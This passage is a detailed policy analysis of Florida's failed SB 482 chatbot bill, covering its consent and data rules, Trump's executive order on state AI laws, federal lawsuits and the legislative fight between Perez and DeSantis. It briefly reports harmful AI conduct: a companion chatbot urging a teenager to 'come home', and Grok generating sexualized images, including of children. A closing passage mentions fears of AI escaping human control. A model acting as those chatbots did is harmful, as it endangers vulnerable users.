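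The bill's time limits also look fairly safe because a parent would set them. In February 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked a Virginia law that itself set a one-hour default limit for users under 16 (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). The rules on closing accounts at a family's request may be even safer, since CCIA and NetChoice did not oppose the similar provisions in HB 3.

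SB 482 gives its controls only to a parent who has consented. If a court blocked the consent requirement, companies could open minors' accounts without asking any parent, and few parents would gain the right to the controls. HB 3 has a fallback for 14- and 15-year-olds in case a court blocks its main provisions, but the Senate staff's analysis of SB 482 describes none. The Senate could have protected the controls by giving them to any parent of a known minor, whether or not the company had asked for that parent's consent.

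## Regulating AI despite the president's order

Even if SB 482 had satisfied the First Amendment, federal law could have overridden it. On 11 December 2025, a week after DeSantis announced his proposals, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage states from regulating AI in ways that conflict with his policy. The order could not have canceled a Florida law, but it could have led to a federal lawsuit against the state or cost it broadband money. By late September 2026, the administration had still not released the funding rules.

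### What the order requires

The order's stated policy is to keep the United States dominant in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), complains that 50 sets of state rules are hard for companies to follow, especially start-ups. It also accuses states of forcing ideological bias into AI models and of regulating beyond their borders. Most of the order consists of instructions to federal officials:

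- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
- The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a review that identifies "onerous" state AI laws. It must include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
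- The Commerce Department had the same 90 days to issue a notice making states with onerous laws ineligible for certain broadband money. Other agencies must consider similar conditions for their discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. Its deadline is 90 days after the Commerce Department publishes its list.
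- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers must recommend a law for Congress to pass that would displace conflicting state laws.

The order calls for a national framework that protects children, and it forbids the advisers to recommend overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. They also may not recommend overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms, or on state governments' own purchase and use of AI.

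Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that the order's exception for child safety laws limits only the recommendation to Congress. The task force could still sue over a child safety law, and agencies could still withhold grants because of one. The law firm ZwillGen was therefore too broad when it described child safety as "explicitly carved out" of the federal effort in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

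The exception suggests what the White House wants, since a leaked draft of the order did not mention children. But Bullock doubts that the administration could leave every child safety law alone, because states could recast many of the laws it dislikes as child safety laws.

### Whether an order can displace a state law

DeSantis argued that states could still regulate AI because an executive order does not by itself displace state law. Central Florida Public Media reported in December 2025 that he expected his plan to move forward, and WUWF reported in January that he was still pressing for it after Trump's order. In April he put it on the special session's agenda. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AI Bill Fight Previews Paths for GOP Messaging in 2026* (2026) called him an "AI skeptic" and described a split among Republicans over whether states should regulate the industry.

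DeSantis was right about the law. The Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" but does not mention executive orders. Congress can displace state law by saying so in a statute, by regulating a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room, or by passing a law that conflicts with the state's. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, for example, displaces inconsistent state rules on how websites collect data from children under 13.

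A federal agency's rule can also displace state law, but generally only if Congress gave the agency that power. Bullock concludes that a president generally cannot displace state law alone and that this order does not claim to. Presidents can sometimes do more when they use a power Congress gave them, but this order only instructs federal officials and tells them to follow existing law. It also states that it is not intended to create enforceable rights, so a company accused of breaking SB 482 would have gained little by citing it.

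But DeSantis's argument settles only whether Florida could have enforced its law. The state might still have had to defend the law in court, or wait years for federal money while judges decided whether the administration could withhold it.

### Whether the bill was "in line with what Trump wants"

At the January hearing, Leek said his bill's protections for minors and adults "are in line with what Trump wants", WUWF reported. The claim is more convincing about the protections for minors than about those for adults.

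| Part of SB 482 | Fit with the order | Risk of an "onerous" label |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent and controls | Child safety | Low |
| Duty to keep sexual material from minors | Child safety | Low |
| Rules for AI tools in schools | Child safety and, in public schools, the government's own use of AI | Low |
| Limits on government contracts | Government purchasing | Very low |
| Consent for commercial AI-made likenesses | No exception, but largely repeats existing law | Low |
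| Chatbot notices to users of all ages | No exception for adults | Moderate |
| Limits on selling or disclosing personal data | No exception | High |

The notices carry some risk because the Commerce Department must look for unconstitutional disclosure requirements. The hourly notice to adults is a more likely target than the opening one, which is easier to defend under the First Amendment.

Of the bill's provisions, the data rule fits the president's order least well. It covers almost any business that uses AI, whether or not children are involved, and a start-up could fairly call that onerous. Leek could have made his claim much stronger by limiting the rule to companion chatbots.

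The order's objection about truthful outputs hardly applies to SB 482, which would not have required a chatbot to say anything false. The bill's notices would have corrected a false impression. Filtering out sexual replies to minors would change a chatbot's output, but the purpose would be to withhold unsuitable material, not to replace true statements with false ones.

Leek's claim also leaves out who should make the rules. Trump wanted Congress to protect children through one national framework, so a state bill with the same aim would still have added to the 50 sets of rules he complains about in the order. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) could not tell whether the Commerce Department would list California's and New York's companion chatbot laws, the closest existing models for Florida's.

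### The federal government's court cases

The Justice Department created the task force in a memo dated 9 January 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). The order suggested two main arguments the task force could use against state laws. One was that existing federal regulations displace them. Bullock expected this argument to yield few good cases because there were few federal AI regulations for state laws to conflict with.

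The other argument relies on the "dormant" commerce clause, a limit on state power that courts infer from Congress's authority over trade between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state law generally violates this limit only if it is meant to favor in-state businesses over out-of-state ones. Supporters of the order prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which also lets courts strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

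Bullock thinks the prominent state AI laws would probably survive either test. In *Pike*, Arizona had required companies to pack Arizona cantaloupes within the state, mainly to help its growers. The Court distinguished that rule from safety laws, which states have long been free to make.

SB 482 would probably have survived a challenge too. Its duties would have applied equally to chatbot companies in Miami and San Francisco. A challenger might have argued that the exemption for large theme parks favored a major Florida industry. But the exemption depends on a park's size and attendance, and many of the companies that own such parks also do business elsewhere.

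When the Justice Department did go to court, it made a different argument. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April over a Colorado law that required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as mortgage lending and hiring, and the department asked to join the suit later that month. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect racial and other groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

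The law firm Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. It is unclear how much the task force was involved. The department's announcement quotes the heads of its Civil Rights and Civil Divisions and does not mention the task force. When Axios asked whether the lawsuit was part of the work on state AI laws, the department did not immediately respond (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

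Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block (2026). By July the state had repealed its original rules, as Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026). The lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but Governor Jared Polis had already criticized the law after signing it and, according to Bullock, had supported federal preemption to get rid of it.

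xAI's failed attempt to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools is more relevant to Florida because it concerns sexual images. In August the Justice Department backed the company's challenge, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government take a position without becoming a party to the case. The filing cites Trump's order and argues that Minnesota defines intimate body parts more broadly than federal law does. In the department's example, the ban would cover an AI-made image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

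Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, responded by citing the record of xAI's chatbot, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

Minnesota's law protects adults as well as children, and the department objected to its breadth rather than its purpose. Still, the filing shows that a state could not count on the administration to stay out of a case just because the law also protected children. Florida would have been safest defending rules that apply only to minors and define sexual material narrowly, as SB 482 does.

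The Justice Department created another AI task force in November 2026, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, 2026).

### The missing list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline to publish its list of onerous laws, and still had not published it when Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado case in a May newsletter. Without the list, Florida's legislators could not know whether the administration would object to SB 482, and the FCC's 90 days could not begin.

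The order would deny states with onerous AI laws "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to expand high-speed internet. About $21 billion of this money remains for purposes other than the first round of construction, such as mapping coverage and helping people get online.

Bullock thinks the order's funding conditions are the part most likely to influence state legislators. He cites Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry's argument that small conservative states with many rural residents need broadband money, while California and New York can afford to give it up. Because Florida is large, it could manage without the money more easily than most conservative states, but its Republican legislators also had a political reason to avoid a fight with Trump.

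It is uncertain whether the administration could legally withhold the money. States could argue that Congress set a formula for distributing it and did not let the Commerce Department add conditions about AI. The order's rationale is that varied state AI laws threaten broadband projects. Bullock finds this implausible, since a law about AI companies' disclosures would hardly affect anyone laying cable.

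A ruling in a similar dispute gives states some hope. The Department of Transportation tried to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the conditions exceeded the department's authority, were arbitrary and violated constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

States would have a harder case over broadband. Congress exempted decisions under the program from the law that normally lets courts strike down arbitrary agency actions. Congress also told courts hearing lawsuits under the broadband statute itself to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that standard by arguing that the department acted entirely outside the statute, but courts accept such arguments only in narrow circumstances.

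By late September the administration had neither released the notice on AI laws nor told states how they could spend the broadband money, though senators from both parties had asked for an answer, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). Earlier that month NTIA had said that some of the money would pay to connect homes and businesses the first round had missed, and that further guidance was not coming right away, Neenan reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

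The delay weakened the threat, because states without AI laws were waiting for the money too. But it also left a cautious legislature unsure for longer about what it would lose by passing a bill.

Other federal grants could pose a separate risk. Under the order, agencies might let a state with a conflicting law receive a grant if it agrees not to enforce that law during the grant period. Florida's attorney general could have signed such an agreement and stopped bringing cases under SB 482. Children could probably still have sued on their own.

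### The FTC and the FCC

In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI law as its example and argued that federal law displaces such a statute "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The proposal came about four months after the order's deadline, and Colorado had already repealed the original rules by then.

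The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the agency cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that judging which AI answers are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment (EFF, 2026). Before the proposal appeared, Bullock had pointed out that a practice is deceptive under FTC precedent only if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, and that Colorado's law did not require companies to mislead anyone.

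The FTC's theory would have given companies little help against SB 482. Telling users that a chatbot is not human makes deception less likely, and requiring a parent's consent does not change the chatbot's answers.

The FCC has an even weaker basis for acting. Congress authorized it to regulate telecommunications services, and AI is not one. According to Bullock, even Lawrence Spiwak, who supports displacing state AI laws, considers it "highly unlikely" that the FCC could do so. A disclosure standard for AI models might not affect SB 482 anyway, because most of the bill concerns children's accounts, chatbot notices and personal data.

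### The case for one national rule

Technology companies have a practical reason to want one set of rules. Tom Mann of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said "fragmented state laws" make it harder to offer new features in a particular state, according to WUWF. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

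A company with one companion app for 16-year-olds could face different rules in different states. Florida's bill would have required a parent's consent and an hourly reminder. From July 2027, California will require apps to end a child's session after an hour by default. A Michigan bill that has passed one chamber, SB 760, includes age checks but no parental consent, according to the tracker. A large company can build three versions of its app, but a small one might leave a state or drop a useful feature everywhere.

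Some supporters of a national rule would treat children's safety separately. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, wants Congress to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Leek has a similar position on what the rules should cover, but the institute wants Congress to write them.

Leek replied at the January hearing that Congress had not acted. Different state rules are also less of a burden than their number suggests, because a company can often satisfy several by following the strictest. An app that reminds children to take a break every hour would also comply with a rule requiring a reminder every three hours. Differing definitions cause companies more trouble, since the same assistant may count as a companion chatbot in one state but not in another.

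States can also learn from each other's choices. In *Ross*, Justice Neil Gorsuch defended states' freedom to "try novel social and economic experiments". Nobody knows yet whether an hourly reminder, a time limit or a parent's consent protects children best, and a single national rule adopted now would make it harder to compare these approaches.

The argument for waiting is therefore weak for children's accounts, because the possible harm is serious and Congress has set no comparable rule. It is stronger for SB 482's data rule, because a national privacy law would spare ordinary online businesses, most of which have little to do with chatbots, from following a different rule on routine disclosures in each state.

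### What Congress has considered

Congress could settle the dispute by passing a statute. In June 2025, supporters of preemption tried to add a pause on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The final version of the pause made an exception for children's online safety, but the provision was removed before the bill passed. In March 2026 the White House issued a National AI Legislative Framework, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026), but it has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

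Two later proposals would have affected a bill like SB 482 differently:

- In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would displace some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
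- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Most of SB 482 would probably have survived the House draft, because the bill regulates how companies offer chatbots to the public, not how they develop models. The Senate draft could have been a greater threat, depending on its exceptions. Under Trump's order, his advisers must leave child safety laws out of their recommendation, but Congress can ignore that limit.

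Members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Smith argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the Democrats' victory in the November midterms will not end the differences between states but could lead to a federal standard. Daniel Perez, then Florida's House Speaker, preferred to leave the rules to the federal government, though Congress had not yet passed a law to set them.

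### The states that went ahead

California and New York already had companion chatbot laws, and California tightened its own in September 2026. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska now regulate chatbots too, according to Eichen.

These states include Idaho and Iowa, where Republicans control the legislature, and California, Colorado and New York, where Democrats do. DeSantis was therefore not alone in thinking that a Republican state could regulate chatbots while Trump was asking for a national rule.

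The tracker also shows that the bills vary in what they cover, from regular disclosures and age checks to advertising and the use of conversations to train AI. Michigan's SB 760 would address several problems that Florida's bill did not, including features that keep users engaged and the use of data for training. A state that wanted to limit the federal risk could have chosen such protections for minors and left general data rules to a separate bill. The Justice Department's filings in Colorado and Minnesota concerned discrimination and sexual images, and neither challenged a companion chatbot law.

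## Getting the bill through the legislature

SB 482 won every vote legislators took on it. The Senate passed it 35–2 in March and passed a refiled version 37–1 in April. The bill failed because House Speaker Daniel Perez, who had great influence over which bills reached a vote, would not let the House consider it.

### The industry's objections

On 9 January, twelve days before the first hearing, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote to Leek and the other senators to oppose SB 482. The group was already challenging two Florida laws in court, one on social media accounts for children and an older one on how platforms moderate content. CCIA (2026) objected first to the bill's scope, arguing that its definitions would cover customer service chats, office software, educational platforms and tools for people with disabilities. It warned that companies unsure of their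 duties might then remove features or withdraw from Florida.

Leek's February rewrite included new definitions, and on the Senate floor in March he said companion chatbots were "not the bots that you may run into" when asking a website a routine question, according to WUSF's *Florida Senate approves 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2026). That is a fair reply about parental consent, since the February definition leaves out most help bots. But the hourly notice would still apply to help bots, and the data rule would apply to almost any business that uses AI.

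Some critics exaggerated the problem. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group that opposed SB 482, suggested that even weather apps might have faced the bill's "onerous requirements" (*Profile in Courage*, 2026). A weather app makes predictions, so it could count as AI, and its maker would then have had to follow the data rule. But an app with no chatbot would not have needed parental consent or hourly notices.

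CCIA also objected to the cost of complying and of being sued. It said that punitive damages and private lawsuits would hurt small companies most, and that the bill did not define "knowing or reckless". It preferred enforcement by a regulator, with a chance to correct honest mistakes. The Senate partly met this request in its February rewrite, which let the Department of Legal Affairs offer companies 45 days to fix a violation. In its *Weekly Legislative Update from February 20, 2026* (2026), Associated Industries of Florida credited the rewrite with progress but still opposed the bill, partly over "expanded litigation exposure".

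The missing definition was a minor fault, because courts apply tests of knowledge and recklessness in many kinds of cases. CCIA could have made a stronger complaint that the bill did not say what counts as a single violation. The maximum penalty for 1,000 children's accounts could therefore have been anywhere from $50,000 to $1.5 billion.

In its free-expression objection, CCIA predicted that companies would exclude minors rather than give parents access to every conversation and risk penalties. Teenagers would then lose tools they use for schoolwork and creative writing. This is plausible for companion apps, because Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025 without any such law. Many of the bill's supporters would have welcomed that result, but it would have been a real loss if the makers of general-purpose assistants had also excluded minors.

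Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, called the bill's protections "basic steps" in the Miami Herald op-ed *House speaker failed Florida's parents by blocking AI Bill of Rights*. That does not answer the constitutional objection. Supporters got a stronger answer to that objection in October, when a federal appeals court ruled that Florida's similar rule for social media was probably constitutional, but the bill had failed months earlier.

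Business critics and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance also raised privacy concerns. AIF warned of "age-verification mandates", and the Alliance predicted a "show-your-papers system". SB 482 does not mandate age verification, but the concern had some basis, because a company might have checked ages to avoid being accused of recklessness.

CCIA had a narrower objection to the likeness rule. It feared that companies offering general-purpose AI tools would be liable when customers used them to exploit someone's image. It wanted liability to depend on actual knowledge, and it asked for a procedure for removing material after a complaint. According to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the rule would apply to anyone who publishes, displays or otherwise publicly uses a likeness commercially. A company that only supplied the software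 would have a good defense, but a website that displayed a customer's ad might not. Making the website liable only if it had actual knowledge would have met the objection without protecting the advertiser.

CCIA complained in its letter about a patchwork of state laws, and Leek gave his usual answer that Congress had not acted. CCIA also wrote that detailed state rules soon become outdated. In September, California voted to replace parts of a chatbot law that had been in force for less than nine months, which gave that point some support but also showed that a state can correct its rules quickly.

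Tom Mann of CCIA said the bill would add burdens "without delivering clear safety benefits", as quoted in CBS News' *Florida Senate backs "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" amid tech group's opposition*. Leek pointed to "devastating testimony" from parents and said that consent and reminders would make the technology more transparent. Transparency is a more modest goal than safety, and nobody had good evidence that reminders make users safer. Mann's criticism is less persuasive when applied to the duty to keep sexual material from minors, because that duty addresses a specific and well-documented failure.

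Senate President Ben Albritton gave a different reason for the bill. He said it was "not moral" for a computer to advise someone seeking mental health treatment, though SB 482 would not have stopped chatbots from giving such advice.

### The Senate votes

The Senate Appropriations Committee had about a day to read the text it approved. The Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026) shows that Leek filed a full rewrite on the evening of 16 February and replaced it with another at 1:06 p.m. the next day. The committee, scheduled to meet at 1:30 p.m. on the 18th, approved the second rewrite 18–0.

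The bill was on the Senate's calendar for 25 and 26 February, but senators postponed it both times and did not debate it until 4 March. The delay used up a week when the session had just over two weeks left, but it probably made no difference, because Perez opposed the bill itself and did not cite a lack of time.

Leek opened the debate by reading words a chatbot had written to Sewell Setzer: "Come home, my sweet king" (Russon, 2026, *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out*). He spoke of an "inherent evilness" in letting machines sustain relationships that users believe are real. Senator Gayle Harrell called the bill the start of a conversation that would take several years. The Senate amended the bill and passed it that evening.

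Erin Grall and Don Gaetz cast the two votes against the bill. Grall, who had wanted schools to get a parent's permission for AI tools, feared that busy parents would overlook a notice telling them how to opt out. Leek, however, said that if permission were required, students with disabilities and those learning English might lose tools they already used because their parents had not been paying attention. Neither Russon nor WUSF reported a reason for Gaetz's vote.

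Grall objected that the bill was too weak, so her vote was not a sign of support for the technology industry. The 35 votes in favor are weaker evidence of support than they look, because Perez had told reporters earlier the same day that the federal government should handle AI. Senators could therefore vote for the bill knowing it was unlikely to become law and that they would probably not have to answer for its effects on businesses in their districts.

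### Why the House did not vote

The House companion, HB 1395, was assigned to four committees and subcommittees, but none of them heard it. The House did not assign SB 482 to any committee. It listed the bill as "in messages", meaning that the Senate had sent it over and the House had not yet taken it up, from 5 March until the bill died on 13 March. SB 7030, a linked Senate bill on public records and the Department of Legal Affairs' investigations, also died in messages.

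Perez's reason throughout was that "the federal government should take care of AI", as he put it on 4 March. He said then that he expected the White House to act at the right time to protect children. In a television interview before the April session, he said that neither Trump's executive order nor the proposed federal legislation contained a "mandate" for states to produce 50 different proposals, according to WLRN's *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026). In April he also called AI a national security concern.

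The point about a mandate has little legal force because Trump's order did not displace state law. Perez's argument is stronger as a view about policy. A Speaker can reasonably think that one national rule would serve companies and families better than 50, and that Florida should not undercut a president of his own party. But children get no new protection in the meantime. Steinhauser made this objection in his op-ed, writing that a national framework might bring consistency in theory but that Congress had not produced a workable one.

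Perez's record mostly fits his explanation. The House passed SB 484, the data center bill, after its members talked with the White House and rewrote it. So he was willing to let the House regulate part of the AI industry when the administration had a say in the result.

### The feud, the White House and the money

Perez and DeSantis had been at odds since Perez became Speaker. For most of the previous six years the House had given the governor almost anything he wanted, but Perez insisted on its independence, according to WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026). Axios' *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* traces the governor's loss of influence to his defeat by Trump in the 2024 presidential primaries, after which Florida Republicans could defy him without appearing disloyal to Trump.

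The feud made it easier for Perez to refuse, but it does not explain all his decisions on DeSantis's proposals. In April he agreed to take up the governor's congressional map, which Trump also backed. He said he rejected the governor's vaccine bill because he was uncomfortable with children going to school with measles or mumps. Perez had two reasons to reject the AI bill, and either might have been enough, so it is hard to tell how much the feud mattered.

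The best evidence of outside influence is WLRN's report that the Trump administration contacted Perez to discourage the bill. The report supports his claim that he was following the president's policy, but it does not show whether the contact changed his mind, since he may already have agreed with that policy.

There is less evidence about the industry. CCIA and AIF lobbied openly against the bill, as is ordinary, and addressed the positions described above to senators or Senate committees. The largest documented sum was $5 million, which one of the country's leading pro-AI super PACs gave in March to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman who was running for governor and had no vote in the state legislature. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. The donation shows that the AI industry's allies cared who governed Florida next, but it is not evidence that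 anyone paid the House to stop SB 482.

DeSantis nonetheless accused House Republicans of catering to a "Big Tech cartel". Steinhauser wrote in an op-ed that Perez's decision played into the industry's hands and referred to Silicon Valley voices backed by millions of dollars. Neither DeSantis, in the remarks WLRN reported, nor Steinhauser identified a payment to Perez or a promise from him. The outcome suited the industry, which is a reason to look for its influence, but the same outcome would be expected if Perez simply agreed with Trump.

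A business group's support for a candidate is also a poor guide to what that candidate will do about AI. AIF endorsed both Donalds and James Uthmeier, the attorney general who sued OpenAI.

### The April special session

DeSantis gave the bill a second chance by adding it to the agenda of a four-day session on redistricting, which began on 28 April. Albritton promised that the text would be identical to the version the Senate had passed in March. Senator Jason Brodeur filed it on 24 April as SB 2-D. The Florida Senate staff's summary repeats the March definition of AI, and the official descriptions of the two bills list the same main provisions. SB 2-D also kept the starting date of 1 July, which would have left companies about two months to prepare.

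The refiled bill kept the broad data rule and the duties towards adults, the parts hardest to describe as child safety, and made none of the changes that might have won over the House. A version limited to minors would have been easier to reconcile with Trump's order, so Perez would have found it harder to reject on those grounds. DeSantis and Albritton instead relied on political pressure, which had already failed once.

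Perez ended the attempt within minutes of opening the session. He told the chamber that no House member had filed a bill on AI or vaccines beforehand and that "consequently, we will not be taking up those issues". The House would vote on the map the next day and then adjourn.

This explanation was accurate but incomplete, because the House can take up a bill the Senate has passed without having one of its own. According to the Florida Senate's *SB 2-D* (2026), the House received the bill on 28 April, gave it a first reading and referred it to a subcommittee, where it died the following day. HB 1395 had died in the same subcommittee in March. The lack of a House bill does suggest that no member was willing to challenge the Speaker, though members may have thought it pointless to file one.

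Despite Perez's announcement, the Senate withdrew SB 2-D from its Rules Committee and passed it 37–1 on the opening day. It postponed the vaccine bill, and a spokeswoman for Albritton said the delay would leave more committee time for redistricting. The Senate had passed both measures in the regular session, so its choice to revive only the AI bill suggests that senators cared about it for their own reasons, not just as a favor to the governor.

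Grall cast the only vote against the bill. She still disliked the opt-out for schools and complained that the bill gave people no right to sue. SB 482 would have let minors sue over violations of the rules on their accounts, so if the text was unchanged, her complaint applied to everyone else, including parents suing on their own behalf. In January, CCIA had complained that the bill allowed too many private lawsuits. A future sponsor could not satisfy both, and a business-friendly House would be less likely to accept Grall's position.

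DeSantis called the House's refusal "typical political shenanigans". Term limits would force DeSantis out of office in January, so he had little left to threaten Perez with.

### Prospects for 2027

Florida now has a governor-elect, a new Speaker and a new Senate president. Byron Donalds defeated the Democrat David Jolly on 3 November. He led by 50.1% to 48.7% when the Associated Press called the race (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). He takes office on 5 January 2027 (Soule and Newborn, 2026, *Republican Byron Donalds wins Florida governor’s race*).

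The bill will therefore lose its most powerful supporter. Trump campaigned for Donalds, which may make the new governor reluctant to sign a law that the White House opposes. The super PAC's donation may add to that reluctance. But voters' anger about data centers was an issue in a close race, so Donalds also has a reason not to look too friendly to AI companies. It is unclear whether he would sign a bill limited to children's safety. If he vetoed one, two-thirds of each chamber could override him.

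The House has changed more clearly. After it had left AI rules to the federal government for two years, Sam Garrison, the new Speaker, urged members on 17 November to treat the technology's dangers as urgent, according to *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026). The speech was a notable change of tone because Garrison had joined Perez in addressing reporters on the day the House rejected SB 2-D.

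It was also about a different danger, AI systems that improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer understand or control them. "This is not science fiction," Garrison said, as quoted by The Miami Focal. He asked members whether people were AI's tool or AI was theirs. SB 482 does not address self-improving systems, and a legislator who shares Garrison's fear might regulate the companies that train the most advanced models and leave companion apps alone.

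Such a bill would face a greater risk from Congress than SB 482 does. The draft that two members of Congress released in June would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but would leave most of SB 482 intact. If Congress adopted something similar, Florida could do less about the danger Garrison described than about the one Leek described.

Garrison's new Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee will examine AI and oversee the state's technology services. It could give a chatbot bill the House hearing that HB 1395 never had, or it could spend its time on government computer systems.

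Jim Boyd, the new Senate president, concentrated on the cost of living in the remarks The Miami Focal quoted, but *Affordability and AI are on the agenda* (Goñi-Lessan and Roher, 2026) reports that the leaders of both chambers promised to guard against AI's effects. *Facing headwinds, Florida GOP leaders prepare for a legislative reset* (Kam, 2026) reports that the two had also signaled before the election that they would work closely together after two turbulent years. Better relations between the chambers would help a chatbot bill, since the Senate has already passed one twice.

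Democrats could also help. Christine Hunschofsky, who sponsored the bill that would have required chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, now leads the House Democrats. Her caucus holds 50 of the House's 120 seats, its most in decades, so a chatbot bill could pass even if many Republicans followed Trump's position, provided Garrison allowed a vote.

The legislature has other urgent work. *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) reports that voters approved a property tax cut in November that local governments expect to cost them $12 billion, and that both leaders have expressed concern about a coming special session on it. Proposed House rules would also set an earlier deadline for filing bills, leaving less time to draft a complicated one.

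No successor to SB 482 appears to have been filed for 2027 by early December. Uthmeier's proposal for criminal penalties and SB 2-D are both possible starting points, but a narrower bill, such as one confined to children's use of chatbots, would better fit the pattern of Florida's existing laws. FSU College of Law's *Florida's Current Approach to Artificial Intelligence* notes that the state has dealt with AI one subject at a time, through separate measures on matters such as election ads and government operations. A bill limited to children's use of chatbots would also give Donalds and House Republicans fewer reasons to leave the matter to Congress.
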